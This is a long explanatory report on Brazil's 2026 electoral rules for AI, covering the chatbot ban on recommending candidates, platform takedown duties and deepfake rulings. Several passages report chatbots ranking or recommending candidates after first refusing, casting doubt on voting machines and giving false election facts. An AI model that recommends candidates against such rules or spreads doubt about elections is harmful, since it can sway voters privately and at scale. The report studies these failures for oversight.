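Other early tests found plainer breaches. Some weeks after the court adopted the rule, the news agency AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini who the best candidates were, and all three answered the question (The Star, *Chatbots at the ballot box*, 2026). ChatGPT called Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema, a former governor of Minas Gerais, the "technically" best options, although Freitas had already ruled out running for president. In March, the fact-checkers at Aos Fatos (2026) published a conversation in which they asked ChatGPT to rank the presidential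 hopefuls, starting with the "least corrupt". It agreed, picked six names and proposed to judge them by investigations, convictions and public image.

The campaign group Ekō reached a similar conclusion in August. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave false or misleading information and recommended candidates. Lopes (2026) reported in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* that the newspaper Correio Braziliense ran its own test and found that the services differed.

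By far the largest sample appeared in late September. *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) reports that researchers analysed 18,360 answers from 1,679 conversations with Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Google's AI Mode and Grok. They found that the tools suggested candidates and could influence voters' decisions. The conversations averaged about 11 answers each, against one in the ITS Rio tests, so this study could capture what happens when a user keeps pressing after a first refusal. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) describes that pattern in its headline, which continues "then pick one anyway".

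The Brazilian Report also found that chatbots mostly got the facts of the election right but still cast doubt on the country's voting machines. Mori (2026) reported in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo* that InternetLab, a research centre in São Paulo, had raised the same problem a few days before The Brazilian Report did. Paragraph 1-C doesn't obviously cover this, because doubt about the machines doesn't favour any candidate on its face. According to The Brazilian Report, the electoral court saw little reason to worry.

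Two days before the first round, the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a university and research institute, published a survey that shows how broadly the word "prioritise" could be read. Caparroz (2026) reported in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* that the chatbots avoided recommending a candidate, but 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro put Lula first. Caparroz adds that this is not a sign of political preference. The order could reflect Lula's position as sitting president or his lead in first-round polls that the chatbots cited in the spring. It isn't alphabetical, since Flávio comes before Lula and Bolsonaro before Silva. If judges did treat a fixed order as prioritising, companies could easily solve the problem by shuffling the names.

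These studies used different questions and definitions, so they can't show whether chatbots improved between March and October. In all of them, when chatbots refused to recommend anyone, their answers often still gave some candidates more prominence than others.

As of August, the court had no public test of its own for deciding what counted as a breach. Nascimento (2026) argued that month in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* that Brazil still needed public tests to check whether chatbots obeyed the ban. OpenAI had by then filed a compliance plan, *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), with the TSE. In early September, prosecutors investigating the conduct of big technology companies asked the court about its meetings with AI platforms, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* (2026).

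ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* website offers part of what Nascimento wanted. Every day, it archives chatbots' answers about the races for president and governor, and researchers, journalists and public bodies can request access to the archive. It collects the answers through an API, the connection that software developers use, so they may differ from what a voter sees in the app.

### Does the ban deny voters useful help?

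The ban is based on the assumption that a chatbot's advice can affect votes. The tests above can't confirm this because they recorded chatbots' answers, not how people voted afterwards. Advice probably matters least in the presidential race, since most Brazilians already had a view of Lula and the Bolsonaro family. It could matter more in races where voters know almost nothing about the candidates.

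The objection to the ban is also most persuasive in the races for deputy. Besides the better-known offices, each voter chose a federal deputy and a state or district deputy, and in the larger states hundreds of people run for deputy. Few voters can read hundreds of programmes, and a chatbot could narrow the list for free, using criteria that the voter chooses. Paragraph 1-C forbids a chatbot to suggest a name even to a voter who asks for one, although a neighbour or a newspaper columnist may do so.

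The usual reply is that voters can still get the facts and lose only the advice, which is too unreliable to miss. In March, Perplexity told ITS Rio's researchers that Brazil had no presidential election in 2026, and DeepSeek listed a social organisation as a presidential candidate. The errors in May were milder, mainly out-of-date party memberships, and affected about 4% of answers. But in July the chatbots made more mistakes about candidates for governor than for president, and the error rate was highest in the North and Northeast. They may well be least accurate in the races where voters most need help. A chatbot can also give the same slanted answer in thousands of private conversations, whereas a columnist's bias is visible to every reader.

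This is a good reason to stop chatbots from telling people how to vote, but a weaker reason to stop them from sorting candidates by a criterion that the voter has chosen and can check. The court could have allowed such sorting if the chatbot considered every candidate and showed its sources. Under the broadest reading of the current text, the safest course for a company is to say very little. When the researchers asked who was running for president, Meta AI, the only chatbot with a perfect score in the March tests, replied that it had found no specific information about candidates for that year.

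## What must platforms remove, and what happens if they do not?

The chatbot rules cover what an AI company's own system produces. Social networks and messaging apps have different duties because they carry other people's material. In the earlier example of the candidate for governor of the Federal District, suppose a profile with an invented name posts a video on 10 September in which a clone of her voice promises to close a public hospital. She never said this, the video has no AI label, and it sounds real, so it is unlawful under any definition of a deepfake.

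### Who can complain, and who can order removal

The candidate, her party or the electoral prosecutors can ask the regional court for an injunction. The candidate can also complain directly to the platform. Under Article 9-E of the campaign rules, which the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral expanded in March, platforms must give candidates, parties and party alliances a dedicated way to report breaches.

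That tool is not for voters, but they can complain to the regional courts through a free app called Pardal. According to Correio Braziliense's *TSE contra a desinformação* (2026), the app was due to start taking complaints on 16 August. Users log in with an official digital identity, and the court keeps their names confidential. The regional courts handle complaints under what Brazilian law calls police power (*poder de polícia*), which lets a judge stop unlawful propaganda without waiting for anyone to sue.

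The judge's order sets the deadline for removing the video. On 14 August, in a case about the AI disclosure rules, the TSE (2026) unanimously upheld an injunction that a single judge had granted in part.

### What the platform must do unprompted

Article 9-E makes platforms jointly liable if they fail to take down certain content and accounts immediately during the election period. Joint liability means a candidate harmed by a video could claim damages from the platform as well as from whoever made the video. The liability is administrative as well as civil, but the article does not set a fine.

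The article lists seven "risk cases". Four date from 2024 and have little to do with AI: anti-democratic acts, serious falsehoods that threaten the integrity of the election, threats against electoral staff or court buildings, and hate speech. In March 2026 the court added political violence against women and copies of content that a judge has already ordered removed. It also widened item V, on synthetic content, which covered only missing labels in 2024 and now covers any breach of the AI rules, including the deepfake ban and the blackout around voting day.

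The fake hospital video is an easy case under item V, but a labelled cartoon or a retouched group photo can be much harder. Platforms have to make the same judgements about exemptions and definitions that judges find difficult, for far more posts and in less time.

It is also unclear when a platform is late. Boselli and colleagues, whose three organisations include the free-expression group Artigo 19, ask whether "immediately" is counted from publication, from when the platform learns that the post is unlawful, from a complaint, or from a court order. Suppose the video goes up at 8:00, the candidate reports it at noon, and a judge orders its removal the next afternoon. The platform is already late by noon if the count starts at publication, but if it starts at the court order, the platform is not late until it disobeys the judge.

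Ordinance 463, a later text on how platforms must plan for the election, makes the most lenient reading less likely. It refers to duties to take down content and accounts on the platform's own initiative, without a prior court order (TSE, 2026). But it doesn't settle whether the time limit starts with publication or with a complaint.

### Copies of the video

By the time the judge rules, other people have probably reposted the video. Under Item VI, a platform that knows of an electoral judge's removal order is liable for posts that reproduce, in whole or in part, content identical or "substantially equivalent" to what the judge ordered removed. The candidate does not need a new order for each copy. The judge can also have other platforms notified so that they act before the video spreads there.

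This saves the candidate from going to court over every repost, which would be hopeless in a seven-week campaign. But it also leaves a lot to the platform's judgment. A news report that shows ten seconds of the video to debunk it does reproduce it "in part". A judge would be unlikely to want the report removed, but an automatic filter may not distinguish it from a repost.

Boselli and colleagues point out that item VI also makes the rest of the article harder to interpret. Because only item VI states that no new court order is necessary, a platform could argue that the other six items do require an order. But the court probably added this wording because item VI is the only one that presupposes an earlier order, and it wanted to make clear that one order was enough.

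### If somebody paid to boost it

If a rival campaign pays the platform to promote the video, the campaign must fill in the AI declaration field described earlier. Under Ordinance 463, the platform must explain how it requires and checks this declaration, and how it attaches the answer to the advertisement's record. If the campaign declares that it used AI but the video has no label, the platform has good reason to review the video again. However, a campaign willing to fake a rival's voice may also lie in the declaration.

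Paid posts have their own liability rule, in Article 28. Normally, a platform is liable for a boosted post only if it disobeys a specific court order. The March resolution created four exceptions in paragraph 4-A:

- false or technically unproven claims that discredit the voting machines;
- incitement of crimes against the democratic state;
- posts that encourage the overthrow of the constitutional order;
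- political violence against women.

In these cases, the platform must remove the post without a court order. Deepfakes are not on the list. Read literally, item V of Article 9-E applies to the fake hospital video if it is a free post, but Article 28 requires a court order if it is a paid one. The rules may therefore protect a platform better when it takes money to promote the video than when it only hosts it. The court probably did not intend this. Boselli and colleagues note that Article 9-E could also be applied to paid posts, because the risk cases are so harmful, and they urged the court to say clearly which rule prevails.

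### How the author can appeal

A platform that removes a boosted post under one of the four exceptions must tell the user why and let the user appeal within the service. Under paragraph 4-C, the person who published it can also ask a court to restore it, but has to show that it was lawful.

Boselli and colleagues welcome these as the first such guarantees in Brazil's election rules, but consider them very limited. If a platform removes an ordinary voter's unpaid post under Article 9-E, the resolution gives the voter no matching right to an explanation or an internal appeal. Paragraph 4-C is worded broadly enough that a judge might apply it to unpaid posts too. Even then, the voter would have to go to court over a single post, and could easily win only after the election, when restoring the post would matter much less.

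### The profile behind it

Article 38-A allows a court to permanently remove a whole profile, not just a video, if the profile is demonstrably fake or automated and has repeatedly been used to commit electoral crimes or spread claims that the electoral courts have already found false. A single fake video would not be enough, even if the profile used an invented name. The owner is entitled to a full defence.

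Platforms may delete profiles only if they are fake or automated. If another account breaks election law, a judge can order its suspension and must state how long it lasts. These limits protect real people from losing their accounts over a bad post. Boselli and colleagues prefer them to the court's draft, which would have allowed the removal of fake accounts that had done nothing unlawful.

Article 9-E requires platforms to take down accounts as well as content in the seven risk cases, and it does not limit this to fake accounts. The resolution uses four different words for taking something down. Boselli and colleagues suggest that two may mean a temporary measure and the other two a permanent one. If so, a platform could suspend a real person's account under Article 9-E but could not delete it.

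### The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling

The TSE wrote these duties shortly after the general law on platforms changed. Under Article 19 of the *Marco Civil da Internet*, Brazil's 2014 internet law, platforms were generally liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order. In June 2025, the Supreme Court found the article partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy.

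According to Boselli and colleagues, the ruling makes a platform generally liable if it ignores a notice from the person affected. Liability still requires a court order for crimes against honour, such as defamation, and for services that the Supreme Court called neutral because they do not interfere with content. For advertisements and boosted posts, the court presumes that the platform knew they were unlawful, and the platform must prove that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time. This is roughly the opposite of the TSE's ordinary rule for boosted posts.

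For a list of very serious crimes, platforms must try to stop the content from appearing, but they are liable only for a systemic failure, not for a single post they miss. The TSE's resolution has no such limit, so a platform with good safeguards could in theory be liable for one deepfake it missed.

The ruling does not override the election rules, because one of its theses exempts the specific provisions of electoral legislation and the TSE's own rules. This exemption strengthens the TSE's claim to regulate platforms, otherwise its weakest claim, because the Supreme Court evidently expected the TSE to have rules on the subject. But electoral legislation also includes the court-order rule for boosted posts in Article 57-B of the Elections Law, so a platform could cite the same thesis against the TSE's four exceptions. Boselli and colleagues answer that Article 57-B has the same constitutional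 defect as Article 19.

### The compliance plans

Under Article 125-B, each platform must give the TSE a compliance plan in advance. The plan must set out the platform's measures for each provision, measurable indicators, deadlines and expected results. A company without a plan cannot get the accreditation it needs to sell political advertising.

When the court published the resolution, Boselli and colleagues saw two gaps in it. Nothing clearly required the plans to be public, so they might become a formality. The duty also seemed to apply only to companies that sold political advertising, so a company could avoid it by selling none or by saying it sold none.

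Ordinance 463, which the TSE's president signed on 27 July, covers services with more than five million monthly users in Brazil, including chatbots, whether or not they sell political advertising. The user count combines all of a corporate group's services. The ordinance exempts non-profit encyclopedias, educational archives and services that mainly offer licensed or edited content. Companies must publish a description of each measure and an overall indicator of its results, but may disclose technical details only to the court.

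The ordinance also requires specific commitments. A chatbot company must describe its safeguards against recommending candidates, how it blocks attempts to get around them, and how often it tests them. A social network must explain how it will activate the blackout restrictions automatically and what it will do if that fails.

The penalties are mild compared with the requirements. A company that misses the deadline has five working days to file its plan, and the TSE publicly lists it as not having filed until it does. The court can also demand the missing information directly, and it bars the company from carrying political advertising until it has found the late plan adequate. The advertising ban has little effect on X, which does not allow political advertising in Brazil. Political parties and others entitled to sue under the Elections Law could still take a company to court for breaking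 the ordinance.

The timetable also favoured the companies. The ordinance appeared in the official gazette on 30 July, and plans were due on 16 August, the first day of the official campaign. Any company that filed on time received provisional accreditation before the court had assessed its plan. If the court then wanted changes, it had to give the company at least ten working days. A company that received such a request on Monday 21 September would have had until at least the day after the first round.

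At least some plans were filed and published. OpenAI filed its plan on the last day, and the public version has passages blacked out, including part of the description of ChatGPT Sites, a tool for building websites. OpenAI uses much of the opening part to limit its responsibility. It accepts that the chatbot rules apply to ChatGPT's own answers, but not to material from outside apps that appears inside ChatGPT. For ChatGPT Sites, it compares itself to a web host and makes users responsible for what they publish. It also argues that features such as shared conversation links don't turn ChatGPT into a social network, so the duties to look for risky content and coordinated fake accounts don't apply. Under the ordinance, even an approved plan does not shield the company from liability.

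X Brasil, the Brazilian company behind the social network X, also has a public plan, which covers X's chatbot Grok as well. All companies that had to file a plan owe the court a final report by 19 December 2026. That is nearly two months after the runoff, too late to correct anything in this election, though the reports can help with the next one.

### The July agreements

The TSE had also sought voluntary help. On 16 July, Nunes Marques met representatives of Meta, X, Telegram, Google, LinkedIn, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Joyo (which runs the video app Kwai). According to Correio Braziliense, the companies signed memorandums of understanding and joined the court's permanent programme against disinformation.

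The memorandums differ in what a company does when the court reports a post:

| Company | What it does with the court's reports | What else it offers | If it breaks a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Receives and processes them within 24 hours, but acts only under its own rules | Training for court staff; best efforts to show voters links to official information | No liability or sanctions |
| Telegram | Reviews possible breaches of the TSE's campaign rules | A verified channel for the court; technical help with an official bot | No liability, sanctions or fines |
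| Kwai | Reviews possible breaches of the TSE's campaign rules | An election information page; live broadcasts; training for parties | No penalty clause |

Under X's agreement with the TSE, any action depends exclusively on X's own policies (TSE, 2026). If those policies allowed an unlabelled AI video, X could leave it up without breaking the agreement, though it might still be liable under Article 9-E. Telegram (TSE, 2026) and Kwai (TSE, 2026) made a more useful promise to assess reports against the campaign rules, but neither promised to remove anything.

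In return, the court promised only to name contact people, attend meetings, help organise the training and, in Telegram's case, pay to develop its own bot. All three agreements run until 31 December 2026, and either side can leave at any time with written notice.

The other memorandums are similar. Google told the TSE it would make its best efforts to create a special page for the election. In the TSE's *Memorando de Entendimento n° 24/2026* (2026), LinkedIn agreed to hold regular talks with the court and provide its twice-yearly transparency report in Portuguese.

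Three AI companies joined the programme on the same day: OpenAI, Anthropic and ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software. Santos (2026), in *Brazil’s TSE Brings OpenAI, Anthropic and ElevenLabs Into 2026 Election Disinformation Pact*, says this extends the pact beyond social networks to the makers of generative AI. The step was quicker than some had expected. Fernando Neisser, an election lawyer, had told Courthouse News that the court had memorandums with the social networks but not with OpenAI, and would probably not have one with OpenAI in time for this election. Joining the programme is a more general commitment than a memorandum, which sets out specific actions. The resolution and the ordinance still determine what a company like OpenAI must do about Brazilian elections.

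The court has signed memorandums like these since 2018, and there is some reason to doubt their value. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* summarises investigations from an earlier presidential campaign, which found that companies were not keeping their promises. Meta had approved at least 21 Facebook advertisements containing electoral disinformation in just over a month. The agreements still help get a report to the right person quickly, which is probably the most a voluntary arrangement can do.

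### Too much removal, or too little?

Platforms have a business reason to delete any doubtful post, because they may have to pay damages for leaving up an unlawful one but usually risk only angering a user if they delete a lawful one. Vaguer rules lead platforms to delete more lawful speech, and the requirement to remove content "immediately" is very vague because it doesn't specify when the clock starts.

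Political satire is especially exposed to these rules. Boselli and colleagues give the example of Bruno Sartori, a Brazilian known for comic deepfakes of politicians. Article 27 protects what voters say online unless it offends a candidate's or party's honour or image, or spreads known falsehoods. In March, the TSE corrected an outdated reference in that article to point to Article 9-C, which bans both fabricated falsehoods and deepfakes. It is unclear whether Article 27 now incorporates both bans or only the first. If it incorporates both, a voter's parody could be unlawful even if nobody would believe it, at least under the wide definition of a deepfake that applied until September.

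Some safeguards reduce the risk. Ordinance 463 does not set removal quotas, and it requires companies to explain how they avoid interfering with lawful content. They must also measure false positives (lawful posts that their systems wrongly flag), though they may describe these in general terms if exact figures are impractical. The TSE also has to keep a public database of its decisions on serious falsehoods about the election, including refusals to remove content, which would help platforms see what they can safely leave up. But Boselli and colleagues found the database incomplete and hard to use in 2024, and the court did not improve the rule in 2026.

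Other critics worry that platforms do too little. Conectas' *Digital platforms still fail to protect the integrity of elections, study says* reports on a survey of policies at nine social networks and messaging services and five AI systems. The researchers had difficulty finding rules and reporting channels, and companies disclosed little about their plans for Brazilian elections. Grok and Meta's Llama had no identifiable election policy. ChatGPT and Claude did, but the companies gave incomplete information about audits and whether the safeguards worked. Luís Antônio da Silva Filho, an election lawyer, told Correio Braziliense that false content often spreads faster than institutions can respond. Boselli and colleagues also criticise the protection against political violence for covering only women, although gay and transgender candidates face similar attacks.

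These complaints can both be true, because a platform can delete harmless jokes and still miss a convincing fake, particularly if it relies on automatic filters. Heavier liability would probably lead platforms to delete more harmless posts without catching many more fakes. A clear starting point for the deadline and the same right of appeal for free posts as for paid ones would help protect harmless posts, with little harm to candidates.

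### Private messages

None of this helps the candidate much once the hospital video reaches private chats. Article 33 exempts individuals' messages in private or restricted groups, so WhatsApp has no duty under Article 9-E to find and remove a copy that a man forwards to his relatives. This is true even with the order against the original video, because the rule on copies does not apply to exempt messages.

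The exemption makes sense because the Constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and WhatsApp encrypts private chats so that the company cannot read them. A duty to remove false videos from family groups would require someone to inspect their messages.

The exemption does not cover everything on a messaging app. Ordinance 463 applies to services with public channels, communities that anyone can join, and broadcast lists of unlimited reach. The exemption is also only for individuals, so a campaign cannot use it to send unlabelled AI videos to thousands of phones. Many cases in between are unclear. For example, a group with several hundred members may be "restricted" because an administrator has to admit people, even if the administrator admits everyone who asks.

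The exemption is only from the TSE's propaganda rules. Knowingly spreading false claims about a candidate can still be a crime under the Electoral Code. But prosecutors would have to learn of the message and prove that the sender knew it was false, though most people who forward such a video probably believe it.

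## How did judges read the deepfake ban before September 2026?

Many of the videos that reached the courts, including jokes, clumsy edits and a family tribute, were harder to judge than the fake hospital promise. Their legality depended on Article 9-C, which the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral wrote in 2024. In March 2026, the court revised the articles on either side but left the wording of Article 9-C unchanged.

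The article contains two bans. The first, in its opening sentence (the *caput*), forbids campaigns to use fabricated or manipulated content, in any form, to spread facts that are notoriously untrue or taken out of context. It applies only if the content could damage the balance of the contest or the integrity of the election. It does not mention AI, so a photo montage made without AI can violate it.

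Paragraph 1 forbids using synthetic audio or video to harm or favour a candidacy by creating, replacing or altering the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person, "even with authorization". The word "deepfake" follows in brackets, with no further definition.

### Must a deepfake be able to deceive?

The caput requires a falsehood and a risk of damage, but paragraph 1 mentions neither. Judges who read paragraph 1 on its own need to ask only whether somebody digitally faked a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidate's chances. Those who read it with the caput also have to ask whether the fake could mislead voters.

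Both readings have some support. Coura, Liz and Gomes (2026), in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, point out that under Brazilian drafting rules a paragraph should complete the caput (the article's opening provision) or make an exception to it. This suggests that the deepfake ban is one application of the ban on falsehoods. The word "deepfake" also usually means a convincing fake. But if every condition in the caput also applies to the deepfake ban in paragraph 1, that paragraph adds almost nothing, because the caput already prohibits a convincing fake that spreads a damaging falsehood.

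### What the regional courts decided in 2024

The 2024 municipal elections were the first under the ban, and regional courts disagreed over its scope. *Construindo Consensos* (Caballero, Ammon and colleagues, 2024) covers 57 regional cases on deepfakes up to 19 September 2024, nearly all about material published before the official campaign. Some courts applied the ban only to fakes realistic enough to pass for real, while others treated it as total.

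São Paulo's court required a deepfake to be realistic. Tabata Amaral, who was preparing to run for mayor, had posted a video with the face of the sitting mayor, Ricardo Nunes, on the body of Ken from the film *Barbie*. The court unanimously rejected his party's complaint, partly because no voter could think that Nunes had left politics to become Barbie's boyfriend. In Rio Grande do Sul, the court cleared a picture that showed two would-be candidates as a well-known pair of clowns. It adopted the thesis that a crude montage made without AI or sophisticated techniques is not a deepfake, though the picture arguably fell outside paragraph 1 anyway because it was a still. The court in Mato Grosso do Sul found that an AI voice reading out a mocking text about potholes was not a deepfake either.

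A court in Minas Gerais took the opposite view. A candidate for deputy mayor of Uberlândia had posted a video in which his dead grandfather, a four-time mayor, hugged him. The video carried an AI label, and hardly anyone could have believed the hug was real. The court still ordered him to take it down because it considered the ban total, whether or not a video misled voters.

Leite and Azeredo (2025), in *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024*, cover the whole election. Their article appeared in *Estudos Eleitorais*, the TSE's own journal. They searched for regional rulings that mentioned artificial intelligence between March and December 2024 and found 310, though not all of these discussed the new rules. From a closer reading of selected cases, they conclude that judges mainly considered four things:

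- whether the content contained falsehoods or attacks on a candidate's honour, or only acceptable criticism;
- whether an ordinary person could see through the manipulation;
- how widely the content had spread, especially on WhatsApp;
- whether an expert needed to examine it.

None of these tests is in paragraph 1, and they gave judges a lot of discretion. Maranhão's court allowed a WhatsApp video of a fake news bulletin in which the television presenter William Bonner appeared to announce that a town's councillors had been found after more than three years missing. The court thought it was plainly a joke. In another case, it ruled against an Instagram video in which local politicians, in manipulated voices, confessed to belonging to a corrupt gang. The judges accepted that lawyers might find the editing crude, but said the audience was an inland town of about 45,000 voters with all levels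 of education.

That second ruling shows how hard the realism test is to apply. A judge has to guess what other people would believe, and may assume that people in small towns are easier to fool. Crude editing could even count against the accused. In a Pernambuco case about invented statements by a councillor, the court said the speech so obviously didn't match the pictures that nobody needed an expert to prove a deepfake.

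The results on WhatsApp were just as uneven. The regional courts often treated messages in private groups as lawful unless they had gone viral, but they had no common threshold:

| Regional court | Where the video circulated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goiás | One group of 108 people, in a city with more than 150,000 voters | Not unlawful propaganda |
| Pernambuco | Restricted groups with 308 members in total | Unlawful early campaigning |
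| Maranhão | An open group with more than 700 members | Unlawful early campaigning |

Sergipe's court accepted that someone had faked a mayoral candidate's voice to make him seem to praise a rival. Although this was a clear deepfake, the court declined to punish anyone because there was no evidence that the video had spread widely.

Expert evidence mattered most when a candidate's career was at stake. A judge in Minas Gerais had barred a city council candidate from running for office for eight years and fined her R$50,000, in part over a supposed deepfake. The regional court overturned the decision because no expert had examined the audio. The prosecutor and the judge writing the opinion could tell that somebody had cut the recording, but not that anyone had used AI.

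### The same verbs in two articles

By early 2026, election lawyers were asking the TSE to rewrite the rule. Coura, Liz and Gomes belong to the Brazilian Academy of Electoral and Political Law (ABRADEP), which sent their proposals to the court for its February hearings. They argue that the resolution treats similar content inconsistently because it hasn't kept up with the technology. The early deepfakes of 2017 swapped a face in an existing video. Current generators can produce an equally convincing scene from a written prompt, and viewers can't tell which method was used.

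Articles 9-B and 9-C both use the verbs "create" and "replace", but Article 9-B requires only a label, while paragraph 1 of Article 9-C bans the result outright if it involves a person's image or voice. Almost any campaign video has people in it, so the same clip can fall under both articles. Coura and colleagues say that this lets lawyers invoke whichever article suits their client. The overlap also discourages harmless uses, such as dubbing a candidate's speech or making material cheaper and more accessible.

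The words "fictitious person" widen the overlap further. Taken literally, they cover an invented AI presenter, so even a synthetic voice that imitates nobody carries some risk. The pothole ruling from Mato Grosso do Sul suggests that judges would not read the words that broadly, but paragraph 1 does not exclude that reading.

They propose to protect real identities by banning any synthetic content that reuses existing material to simulate a living or dead person, even with that person's consent. Campaigns could still create new scenes and invented narrators, with a permanent label. The caput would cover false or seriously misleading content, whatever tool was used to make it.

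The paper's account of the problem is more convincing than its proposed rule. Under the draft, the ban depends on whether the user supplied existing material, so a realistic video of a rival made from a prompt alone might escape it unless the video also spread a falsehood. Since the paper itself says that the two methods produce indistinguishable results, a judge would often struggle to apply the test. The paper is also unclear about candidates who want to clone themselves. One passage allows people to use generative AI on their own image, but the draft rule forbids candidates to simulate themselves from existing recordings. The TSE did not adopt the paper's wording.

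### The celebrity endorsements in Fortaleza

The TSE interpreted the ban in a case from the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará. Evandro Leitão, the Workers' Party candidate, had posted a TikTok video that used AI to alter the speech of Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo so that each said a slogan supporting him. His rival André Fernandes complained.

In the same campaign, a judge removed broadcasts that used a clip from Fernandes's old YouTube channel to suggest that he took drugs, according to Brasil de Fato's *Disputa acirrada em Fortaleza* (2024). Fernandes said the clip showed a silly teenage challenge. The broadcasts misled voters with real footage of him, not a fabricated face or voice.

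An electoral judge fined Leitão R$15,000 for the celebrity video, but Ceará's regional court cancelled the fine, saying it could not conclude that the video was able to help or harm a candidacy. This subtly changed the test from a deepfake's purpose, which is the test in paragraph 1, to its possible effect.

Fernandes appealed to the TSE, where Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva restored the fine on his own authority. Leitão then asked the full court to reverse him. The TSE's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026) records his main arguments:

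- The rule targets subtle manipulation that spreads falsehoods, whereas this was an obvious joke with crude editing.
- The Supreme Court had held that freedom of expression protects satire, exaggeration and humour.
- Regional courts had required a deepfake to look real.
- Paragraph 1 applies only when the conditions in the caput are also met.
- The TSE had re-examined the facts, which its own precedents forbid at that stage of a case.

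The court unanimously rejected the appeal in an online session that ended on 8 May 2026. Villas Bôas Cueva wrote that the ban in paragraph 1 has an "objective nature". Faking digital content for electoral purposes is enough to break it. The complainant doesn't have to prove that the content could mislead anyone, so the quality of the editing doesn't matter. On this reading, the complaint about the facts also failed, because the TSE accepted the regional court's account of the video and changed only its legal classification.

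He cited two earlier decisions by single TSE judges. In one, Justice André Mendonça upheld a fine for a video that faked Donald Trump's support for a Brazilian candidate. In the other, Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques upheld a ruling against an Instagram deepfake in Pernambuco.

The opinion is weaker on satire. It lists the Supreme Court precedent among Leitão's arguments but never discusses it, and it does not explain why paragraph 1 is separate from the caput. At one point, it describes paragraph 1 as a ban on manipulated content that distorts the facts, which is closer to the caput.

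The fine also required a broad reading of Article 57-D, since Leitão had posted the video on his own profile rather than anonymously. The TSE relied on its own case law, which extends the fine beyond anonymous posts to abuses of free expression online. But the precedent it quoted concerns insulting, defamatory or knowingly false information. A fake endorsement from Tom Cruise neither insults nor defames anyone in the race, so the precedent could cover it only as false information, which is a poor fit for a joke that everybody recognises.

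A judge with 24 hours to decide can apply an objective rule without guessing how gullible a particular town's voters are, and the same video should get the same result in São Paulo and Minas Gerais. But the rule also prohibits much of what Article 9-B appears to permit. Under this reading, a cloned voice is banned even with a label and a signed contract, and Amaral's Ken video would probably be banned too if it counted as electoral propaganda.

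### The football video

In a case about another joke three months later, the court reasoned quite differently. On 13 June 2026, Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy and supporter of President Lula, posted an apparently AI-made football match on Instagram. Lula's team, including Farias, beat opponents who included Flávio Bolsonaro. The caption called the Bolsonaros a family of gangsters and linked their side to militias, the armed criminal groups active in Rio de Janeiro. Flávio Bolsonaro's party, the Liberal Party, complained of early negative campaigning and unlabelled AI content.

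The TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) upheld Mendonça's injunction on 14 August. The injunction had given Farias and Instagram 24 hours to take the post down. Mendonça refused the party's requests for automatic blocking of copies and a general warning to other platforms, since these might also affect journalism or legitimate criticism.

Mendonça said that satire and football metaphors are normal in politics, but he objected that the video showed real people realistically without a clear AI notice. He wrote that the figures did not look like caricatures and that people often watch short clips on social media quickly and without context. Article 9-B requires a label even on an obvious cartoon, so he did not need to show that the video looked real. But an injunction also requires a risk of harm, which may explain why he stressed the realism.

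He then distinguished political criticism from factual accusation. Criticism expresses a judgement or a rhetorical association, while an accusation is a claim that a candidate did something specific that can be checked. The distinction doesn't depend on how harsh the language is. Saying that a candidate is close to criminals, or tolerates them, may therefore be lawful criticism, depending on the context. Saying that the candidate took money from a criminal organisation, or attended a meeting with its members, needs at least some factual basis.

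This distinction is useful for the caput, which applies only to "facts", but less useful for a wordless scene. Nobody would mistake an AI-generated football match for a report of a real game, but someone might make a realistic video of a candidate shaking hands with a gang leader as a metaphor, and viewers might take it as an accusation.

All seven judges upheld the injunction, but Azevedo Marques added a reservation. He thought the post broke both the labelling rule and the deepfake ban. He argued that attributing invented words to someone is itself the falsehood, even when the words are flattering, because voters should decide on the basis of real events.

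Mendonça's order allowed Farias to post the same video again with a proper label. If paragraph 1 is objective and applied to this video, a label should make no difference. Only Azevedo Marques raised this point, although six of the seven judges, including Villas Bôas Cueva, had also joined the May ruling. The order was provisional and did not overrule the Fortaleza decision, so both were still in place when the court took up the Bolsonaro avatar.

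## Why did an AI avatar of Jair Bolsonaro reach the court?

The Liberal Party (PL) chose Senator Flávio Bolsonaro as its presidential candidate at its national convention, held in a São Paulo arena on 25 July 2026. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and the governor of São Paulo, Tarcísio de Freitas, also took part, according to *Flávio Bolsonaro lança candidatura em evento com Milei* (Passos, 2026). Jair Bolsonaro, the candidate's father and the party's best-known politician, could not attend because he was in detention. The campaign used AI so that he could still show his support, according to *A manobra de campanha de Flávio para Bolsonaro ‘participar’ de convenção* (Ribeiro, 2026).

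President Lula's Workers' Party (PT) transcribed the video in a complaint it sent to the Supreme Court the next day. PT (2026) was not a neutral source, but it linked to the recordings, so anyone could check the transcript.

Flávio Bolsonaro had just told the crowd that his father was the victim of a farce and would hand him the presidential sash in January. The presenter then promised him three surprises and asked everyone to look at the big screen. A synthetic Jair Bolsonaro appeared, with a face and voice that PT described as identical to the real ones. It began by saying that it was not him but a simulation of his image and voice made with AI. The party's lawyers later said that a watermark on the picture also disclosed this.

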